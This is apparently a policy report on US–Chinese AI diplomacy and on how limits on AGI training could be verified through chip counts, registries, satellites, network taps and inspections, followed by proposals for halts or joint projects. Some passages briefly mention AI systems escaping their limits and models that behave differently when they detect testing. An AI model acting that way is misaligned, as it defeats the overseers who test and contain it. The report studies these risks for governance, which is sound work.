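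Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists "supporting super intelligence" among the summit's themes. But the main issue left over from Shenzhen is tariffs. By July the Trump administration had cut back the G20's own agenda, and officials already saw the summit as a backdrop for the two presidents (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). The presidents could still use the summit to settle who answers the channel, but neither government has said that they will.

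### The United Nations, the summits and the Manchester Compact

Most other countries would face the consequences of a US–Chinese crisis, and they have tried to build wider forums. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI. Both deal only with civilian uses. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons separately in Geneva since 2017. Their mandate is to propose elements of an agreement by the end of 2026, but they work by consensus, so any large military power can block a result.

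The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have become less supportive of a third process, a series of summits on military AI. Both endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the statement from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

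In the newest proposal, made on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The disclosure of incidents could be the most useful addition to the US–Chinese channel, because an escaped system would spread beyond those two countries.

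The G20 also decides by consensus, so the compact needs US consent. The Trump administration has consistently opposed global rules. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected international control of AI. The United States also voted against appointing the scientific panel. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He seems more willing to make a deal with Xi than to accept rules that apply to everyone, which hurts the compact's prospects but leaves some room for the bilateral talks.

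### Whether these steps matter or take the place of action

Supporters of the talks mostly make modest claims for them. Zhang and Du argue that the United States would benefit from containing an AI-driven cyber incident before it spreads through software that both countries use, and that it need not trust China, share its best models or slow down to do so. At a discussion in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested that engineers compare methods for confining a model and for testing one that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A government could learn a good deal from such an exchange without revealing how capable its own models are.

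Chan also stressed that official talks show Chinese officials and researchers that their leaders approve of the subject. This may be a vague declaration's most valuable effect in Beijing. The Chinese advocate of safety rules who complained about Washington's talk of a race would find it easier to argue for those rules after Xi had publicly called for human control.

Critics can answer that governments are making the commitments that constrain them least. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons changes little if no government wants to let a machine launch them, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* does not expect AI to start a nuclear war anytime soon. Abiri objects that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan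 to compare testing methods touches on this, but companies could ignore even the best methods if no law required their use.

Dialogues and hotlines could also reduce political pressure for stronger measures, because a president can cite them to assure worried voters that the problem is in hand. This effect is hard to measure, and there is a counterexample from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after they agreed to set up their hotline.

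James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiators would need. He recommends standards and guidelines instead. A working incident channel could supply some of that data, since after a few years of alerts both governments would know how often AI systems escape their limits and how much harm they do. But Washington and Beijing would have to report ordinary failures as well as emergencies, and they have not yet agreed to report either in any detail.

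## How limits on AGI development could be verified

The channel that the United States and China agreed to create for AI incidents gives neither government a way to check what the other's companies are building. *Verification* means the technical and legal methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it. Without it, a state that wants a joint limit on AI has to trust its rival to comply. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with a count of chips.

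### Why chips are easier to check than software

Building a leading model takes algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are files, which people can copy quickly and hide almost anywhere. Computing power comes from advanced chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes three bottlenecks in their production: ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes, and needs a large cooling plant.

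*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, uses these facts to propose a scheme that much of the later research builds on. Countries that produce chips would track each one, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Each chip would occasionally record a trace of what it was doing. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the records matched the traces. The scheme covers only specialised data-centre chips, not personal computers.

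### How a treaty limit becomes a number of chips

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones in practice, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The run therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. Of four published proposals, one would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The table shows what such limits mean for a 100-day run.

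| Limit (operations) | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days | Power they draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 290,000 | 290 MW |

Inspectors can count chips and days, though they cannot see individual operations. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day period. If inspectors can confirm that 7 million of them went to permitted work, the other 2 million are too few for a banned run of 10²⁶ operations at ordinary chip speeds, and the company need not explain them. Researchers call this *compute accounting*. Cautious inspectors would want to confirm roughly 7.9 million, because the banned run would take only 1.2 million chip-days at full speed. They would also have to add up unexplained chip-days across periods, since a run can last longer than 90 days.

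Progress in AI steadily weakens any fixed limit. Suppose better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given ability every year, and chips become three times as fast over three years. After three years, about 1,200 new chips could do in 100 days what used to take 29,000 older ones. The treaty would have to lower its limit to an eighth of the original to block the same ability, and inspectors would have to look for far smaller sites. A limit on single training runs also misses other ways to make a model more capable. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers can train a finished model further, reuse an older one, or give a model more computing time when it answers.

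### Production records and registries

A registry would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and track its owner and location until it is destroyed. Inspectors would know how many chips each company should have, but not how they were being used. Companies would have to reveal their purchases, which is a fairly mild intrusion. Koopmanschap and Barten believe no country could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because it would be too large and complex.

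The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and nearly 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving about a million. Nobody is likely to own all of those, but as an upper limit on what a hidden project could have, a million is high, since a million H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in three days.

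In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart estimated that an international registry would take less than a year to set up. In April 2026, Ansari still listed registries as needing engineering work but no new research.

### Checking where the chips are

A registry records where a chip should be, and a remote check can test whether it is there. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area down. The check would show that a chip registered in Malaysia had moved to another continent, but not what it was computing. Nobody has to enter a building, and the owner reveals only a rough location.

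Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The software could be ready soon. Making the check reliable against a determined government is much harder, because it depends on protecting the secret digital key that each chip uses to prove its identity. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away, and in a 2026 review Ansari still describes the tamper-resistant version as being at the research stage. Older chips would also need new equipment or a visit from an inspector.

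### Satellites and electricity records

States can use satellites to look for large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while the equipment at a one-megawatt site resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. Satellites can therefore usually find the sites relevant to a limit of 10²⁶ operations in the table above, but not those relevant to a limit of 10²⁵.

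Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. The number of places to check also rises steeply if the limit covers smaller data centres. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Power companies must cooperate to provide the records, and neither the records nor satellite pictures show whether a data centre is training a banned model or forecasting the weather.

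Both methods work now, within these limits. Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to identify sites that hold about 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large sites.

### Inspections on site

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, check their serial numbers against the registry, and install cameras and seals. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing this immediately because it requires no new technology. It is also the most intrusive method described so far, because it brings foreign inspectors into buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Shavit suggests that an owner worried about this could send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site instead.

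Inspectors could detect a huge banned run by checking a small random sample of chips, because a run that size has to involve many of them. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and has used 8,000 of them for a year on a banned run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. If chips keep a record of their work, each randomly chosen chip has about an 8% chance of revealing the run. Checking 28 chips gives roughly a 90% chance of catching it.

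Shavit also estimated that detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million faster chips would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Under the same assumptions, today's 20.2 million chips would require about 470 inspectors, but raising the limit to 10²⁶ operations would reduce that to fewer than 50. The cost of inspectors is therefore not a serious obstacle. However, the calculation assumes that chips keep trustworthy records, which they do not yet do.

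### Devices that record what chips compute

In Shavit's scheme, a chip would pause at random moments and save a *hash* of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a slight change to the data produces a different code. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could then have part of the training repeated and see whether it produced the same hash. If it did, they would know which training run the chip had worked on and could check whether that run broke the rules.

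Building monitoring into the chips themselves would give the most detailed view, but China and the United States would each worry that the other's chips had hidden functions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it.

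They see more promise in *network taps*, separate devices attached to the network cables. These could use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect or even manufacture together. Developing and installing the taps might take as little as several months of concentrated effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working draft, proposes a system that governments could add to existing data centres. The taps record the traffic, each government reruns a sample of the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two compare their results.

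The cost of taps depends on where they are placed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's cost, and taps on its internal connections about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million at the boundary and $20 million to $150 million inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also proposes collecting evidence at the boundary. Taps inside the centre reveal more because they record what the chips send each other, but there is so much of this data that inspectors would probably have to sample it.

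Rerunning a developer's reported work to check it used to be unreliable, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Even if the report was honest, the rerun could give a slightly different answer, which would look like evidence of cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly.

A less intrusive method is to infer what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training this way with 95% accuracy. That would still mean about 50 errors in 1,000 checks, and nobody has systematically tested the method against chip owners who try to disguise their work.

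Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes two of the first hardware trials, which are now under way. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Both firms have an interest in presenting the field as promising, so the published failures will be especially useful. Trials on a few racks can't establish whether the method works across tens of thousands of chips.

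Some designs would enforce a treaty as well as verify it. A chip might need a digital licence that a regulator renews regularly, and slow down or stop without one. Whoever issued the licences could then switch off another country's AI, and Ansari expects many states not to accept one authority holding that power. Requiring several governments to agree before a licence lapses would reduce this danger, but Ansari says nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

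### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large training run involves engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal a violation. An agreement could let inspectors interview staff, and could protect and reward people who report violations confidentially. These methods can uncover things that no sensor would, such as a secret site or a false declaration. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider them relatively simple to set up, because they have precedents and need no new technology.

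Whistleblower programmes and interviews are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. The chances would be lower in a country that might punish an informant's family, so a programme would have to protect people from their own government. Interviews are also personally intrusive, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. Both methods may become less effective as AI agents take over more research, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

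### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI programmes through human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. This requires no treaty, and it can test whether a rival's declarations are complete. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could reliably reveal all the computations in a rival's data centres. A government may also be unable to show other countries its evidence without exposing a source. AI Frontiers adds that spying to check a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets, so it could itself cause a dispute.

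### Combining the layers

Baker and colleagues want several independent layers of verification, so that one can make up for another's failure. If satellites, whistleblowers and spies each had a 40% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, and the three methods were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%.

But the layers have to cover every route to a violation. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 40% in hidden ones, a government planning to cheat would use a hidden one, and better cameras in the declared centres would not help catch it. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the work into four tasks: confirming what declared chips did, testing whether the resulting models meet the rules, accounting for the remaining time on known chips, and looking for unknown chips.

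A rival that faces a 78% chance of detection may decide not to cheat, particularly if the penalty is severe, so the 22% chance of escaping detection is not the chance that it will cheat. But somebody has to impose the penalty, because none of these methods does so on its own.

### Secret sites and research that needs few chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think that as limits get stricter, the search for hidden computing power will fail first. Without deliberate concealment, inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 H100s. If owners try to hide their sites, inspectors could not rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. This conclusion rests mainly on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

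If every new chip went straight into a monitored site, inspectors would only have to find those sold before the agreement, and those chips would become less useful as they aged. This is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search the world for secret data centres.

Counting chips also misses research on better algorithms, which a few people might do with modest equipment. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Verifying much smaller projects would mean monitoring ordinary computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools can delay the technology's spread but may not contain it permanently.

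Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough to respond. A training run that takes 29 days could start and finish between two monthly visits, so the largest sites would need continuous monitoring. Tan expects verification to slow a race during development but to add instability near the end, when a state might break the agreement to try to finish first. A promise to share the gains from AGI could reduce that temptation.

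### Protecting commercial and military secrets

The information that proves a state is keeping an agreement may also help a rival copy its models or attack its data centres. Harack and colleagues propose to address this with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. A developer would first hand over only the fingerprint of its model. Later it would load the model into the neutral centre, where a program would confirm that the fingerprint matched and run the agreed tests. The inspectors would learn whether the model had passed without ever seeing the model itself.

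Both governments would have to trust the building, the chips and the tests, and a flaw in any of them could expose either country's most valuable files. Harack and colleagues call for more research on how to build such a centre safely. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing that equipment. They expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain very hard to verify even after years of work, because armed forces will not want rivals to examine their software.

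### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Shavit took nuclear inspection as a model. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run longer in a different arrangement, for a bomb. The IAEA therefore keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits declared sites, installs cameras and looks for signs of undeclared work. A chip registry and inspections would work similarly. Ansari also borrows the agency's standard of proof. A seal on a container shows that someone has opened it, even though it can't stop them. AI hardware could likewise be designed to reveal tampering, since preventing all of it may be impossible.

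AI differs from nuclear material in several ways that make limits harder to verify and enforce. Nuclear material gives off radiation and can leave traces that inspectors detect in samples, while a stolen AI chip looks like any other computer part from a distance. Inspectors can measure how far a uranium sample has been enriched, but a chip looks the same whether it has been training a permitted model or a banned one. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little over time, while the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. People can also copy a banned model without leaving a trace, so finding the data centre that trained it would not undo the damage.

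The IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would be closer to the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, under which each side let the other inspect its missiles. Those arrangements took decades of technical work. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites, as an example of rivals trying out verification methods together before relying on them. The United States and China have announced nothing similar for AI.

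### How soon verification could be ready

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Political interest has grown since then. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026). The think tank IFP recommends a government-industry consortium to develop verification technology, shared hardware for testing it, and a fully verifiable data centre.

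The most ambitious verification hardware may arrive too late. Some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers as early as 2027, but Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would weaken the registry that the other verification measures depend on.

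If governments wanted an agreement within a year or two, they would have to verify it with registries, inspectors, satellites and informants, perhaps with some network taps. These methods are better suited to checking a simple limit on large training runs than detailed rules about how companies train or use their models. A complete halt would be even easier to check at known sites, because inspectors who can't tell what a group of chips is doing can ask the owner to switch off the power and confirm that it stays off.

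## Proposals to limit, share or jointly run AGI development

Inspectors and registries can show whether a state is following a rule about AI, but governments must first agree on one. The proposals range from stopping all work on superintelligence to being more careful than rivals.

| Proposal | Who has to join | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| A conditional halt | The United States and China, then every country with many advanced chips | Larger AI models and the research behind them |
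| A joint project | Every country that could build AGI alone | Their own AGI projects |
| An "AI cartel" | The leading states and companies | The option of passing off military AI as civilian |
| Shared benefits | The leader and its main rival | For the leader, part of what it would win |
| A coalition's lead | The United States and the allies that control the chip supply | Sales to China and some freedom of action |
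| Caution by one country | Nobody else | Part of its lead |

### A halt until superintelligence is safe

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, possibly for decades. The treaty would restrict training runs according to the number of operations they use.

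| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years |

The ban would start at 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. No one could keep more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together without monitoring, and governments would have 120 days to move all larger groups of chips into monitored sites. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new general-purpose model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

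The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but consider it necessary, because better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, in little more than four years a training run of 10²² operations could match today's runs of 10²⁴, and 16 chips could complete it in a week without anyone's approval. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

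A halt removes the main reason to race, the fear of coming second, but only while each side believes the other has stopped. The draft is weakest in how it would handle cheating by its two most important members. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Surprise inspections need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own suspected sites, and could also block a finding that it was in breach.

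The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence services. As a last resort, it allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and members promise not to retaliate. This might work against a small state. Between the United States and China, it resembles the threat of sabotage in MAIM, and it is just as doubtful that either would carry it out against a nuclear power. The treaty would at least set a limit that both sides had agreed to, but a government that has just broken the treaty can't be relied on to keep its promise not to retaliate.

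A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do that. If either left without meeting these conditions, it would still have its data centres, and 100,000 H100s could finish a training run a hundred times above the cap in about a month. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues did not think this was clearly worth the loss of useful AI.

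A ban on developing superintelligence is fairly popular in the United States. In polling cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Trump, however, wants to keep America's lead. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist and suggest reaching it in stages. The early stages include secure communication channels, similar to the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026.

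AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown instead. The project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its scenario, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan would let many companies and countries catch up so that no small group had a monopoly. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, explains that no state could then safely break the deal by using a large data centre for a sudden bid for superintelligence.

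Letting others catch up is risky because the rivals would be nearly level if the deal collapsed. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety precautions fall to zero as its lead disappears. Critics who want faster progress, according to Semafor, reject the "doomer" idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

Drafters of AI treaties often borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) did before the MIRI draft. The NPT has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states well below what it would otherwise have been. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The NPT survived those four failures, but one superintelligence that escaped control would defeat the purpose of a halt. The NPT also let the five countries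 that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while a halt would require the strongest countries to stop too.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a closer precedent because it bans a whole class of weapons for everyone. Unlike the AI draft, it does not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. States with nuclear weapons also had little military need for biological ones, so they gave up far less by joining than they would by forgoing more capable AI.

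### A single joint project

Countries could also end the race by pooling their researchers and chips in a single joint project and banning work on AGI everywhere else. Supporters often compare this to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. Miles Brundage has described a "CERN for AI", and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote a series of papers in January 2026 on how to design such a project (listed in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*).

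A sole developer would have no competitive reason to cut corners, but it could still make a fatal mistake. Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and that an international body wouldn't either. They would consider a globally monitored project only after a long halt had produced reliable alignment methods.

CERN is also a poor comparison on security, because it does no military work and publishes its results without making any country less safe. An AGI project would produce model weights that could be valuable enough for states to go to war over. Any member might copy the weights, and the host country could seize the facility.

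A member could also cheat by using what its staff had learned at the joint project to run a secret national one. The joint project would therefore need much the same inspections as a halt. Its collapse could be more dangerous than the collapse of a halt, because every member would keep the project's knowledge and perhaps its model weights, and might be closer to AGI than if it had never joined. Joint research on verification would be a safer start. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends it because all countries gain if everyone adopts the results.

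The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from mining onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

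Much of the disagreement over the 1946 plan was about who had to take a risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had the bomb. China might see a joint AGI project the same way if the United States joined with better models and far more chips. Conditions are better now in that neither country yet has a decisive weapon to give up, but they are worse in other ways. The 1946 authority would have taken over mines and a few government plants, while an AGI authority would have to take over the most valuable work of private companies. Software is also much easier to hide than a uranium mine.

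### An "AI cartel"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think that attempts to control AI itself are bound to fail. In their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work. Their argument depends on whether an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. A warship looks different from a freighter, so inspectors can count warships without going aboard. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to look inside the plant. States accept this because an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about their tanks or aircraft. Military and civilian AI systems can look identical, and both are spreading everywhere. To tell them apart, inspectors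 would need to see algorithms, training data and how people use the systems, which would reveal secrets across the whole economy and armed forces.

This is a strong argument against rules on how states may use AI, but a weaker one against a cap on training. An inspector who counts chip-days, or confirms that a data centre is switched off, doesn't need to know whether a model was meant for civilian or military use. But a limit of 16 chips would also apply to data centres that belong to armies and spy agencies, and the MIRI draft suggests gentler monitoring there, where a rival would expect cheating.

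Vaynman and Volpe would instead make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set standards for military systems. The standards might require systems to carry digital watermarks, run on special hardware and isolated networks, or explain their decisions in ways people can check. Members would supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

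States have made technologies easier to tell apart before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while their space programmes kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from open pads. Neither side did this for arms control, but it made missiles much easier to distinguish from space rockets.

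AI companies might have commercial reasons to join. Certified wood sells at a higher price, and some large retailers buy no other kind. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders rely on customs agencies to enforce their certification scheme. AI companies might similarly join to keep selling to armed forces and to influence rules that governments would impose anyway.

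The cartel proposed by Vaynman and Volpe would not slow the race to AGI. It might make rivals less likely to mistake a civilian project for a military one, but a government could leave the watermark off a secret weapon. They also warn that people could retrain a civilian system for combat within hours. The American military is making civilian and military AI harder to separate, since it now runs commercial models from the same companies that serve everyone else.

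Vaynman and Volpe say a cartel is possible only if getting AGI first would not let a state eliminate its adversaries and cheating would bring no large or lasting advantage. A cartel would therefore suit a world in which AGI is not decisive, but the race is dangerous in large part because states fear that AGI could be decisive. A collapse of the cartel would do little harm, because its members would have given up no capabilities and would return to the present confusion.

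### Sharing the benefits

States would also have less reason to race if losing were less terrible. The leader could promise its rivals cheap access to AGI, part of the income or a say in how people use it. It could also promise never to use AGI to overthrow their governments. In the race model where the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, the effect is large:

With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.2 (0.2 ÷ 1) to 0.5 (0.2 ÷ 0.4).

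An enmity of 0.4 means that a state values its rival's success 60% as much as its own. But the rival has to believe the leader's promise to share. If it sees only an even chance that the leader will do so, it values the leader's success 30% as much as its own, which puts enmity at 0.7 and raises safety only to about 0.29. Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect in their model, where a smaller prize for the winner makes it easier for two states to keep a mutual pause.

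Money alone would not be enough, because a rival that can overthrow a state can also take away its share. An assurance against domination is more convincing if the weaker side holds something the leader cannot take back, such as nuclear weapons that would survive an attack or data centres on its own soil, although the data centres would also help the weaker side race. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help states make binding commitments, though this would come too late for the race to build AGI.

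The NPT contains a bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Before the treaty, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Civilian AI could be diverted to military use more easily, because one model may be able to do both kinds of work. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but they still have their arsenals more than half a century later, so a weaker state should probably not rely on vague promises from the leading state.

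The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a global treaty whose purposes include sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its risks and making legitimate decisions. Sharing the benefits is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's goal of global AI dominance, and companies would presumably resist giving away much of their income. If the leading state shared for a few years and then stopped, its rival would have fallen behind for nothing and might be strongly tempted to attack.

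### A lead held by one coalition

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies win the race to AGI and then set the rules. They would use part of their lead to work on safety, and would negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei made a related argument in 2024, but by September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

The coalition would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and the other allies that make advanced chips or the machines used to produce them. It could cut off chips to any country that broke its rules, whether or not that country had agreed to them. But the plan gives outsiders a strong reason to race until the coalition wins, and to build their own chips. If the allies split or the coalition lost its lead, the rivalry would continue with no agreed limits.

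The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent here too. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, not just a lead, and still could not make the Soviet Union accept its terms. Supporters of the coalition can reply that AGI would give Washington much more leverage than a handful of atomic bombs did. But a rival that expected this would have more reason to attack before the coalition built AGI.

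Vaynman and Volpe doubt that any single power could dominate AI, because the technology spreads too easily and has few choke points. They cite DeepSeek's success despite American chip controls. That example became less convincing when Chinese models fell further behind in the autumn of 2026. The claim about choke points also seems wrong, because a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Their doubt would be more justified if China learned to make such machines itself.

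Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the dictator could also be American. Allies could reduce this risk if the system needed their approval to run. Karl Mueller suggests that even a multinational group without China might reassure Beijing, provided the allies could restrain Washington. It is unclear how well they could, since many depend on the United States for their defence.

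### Caution by one country and pressure from others

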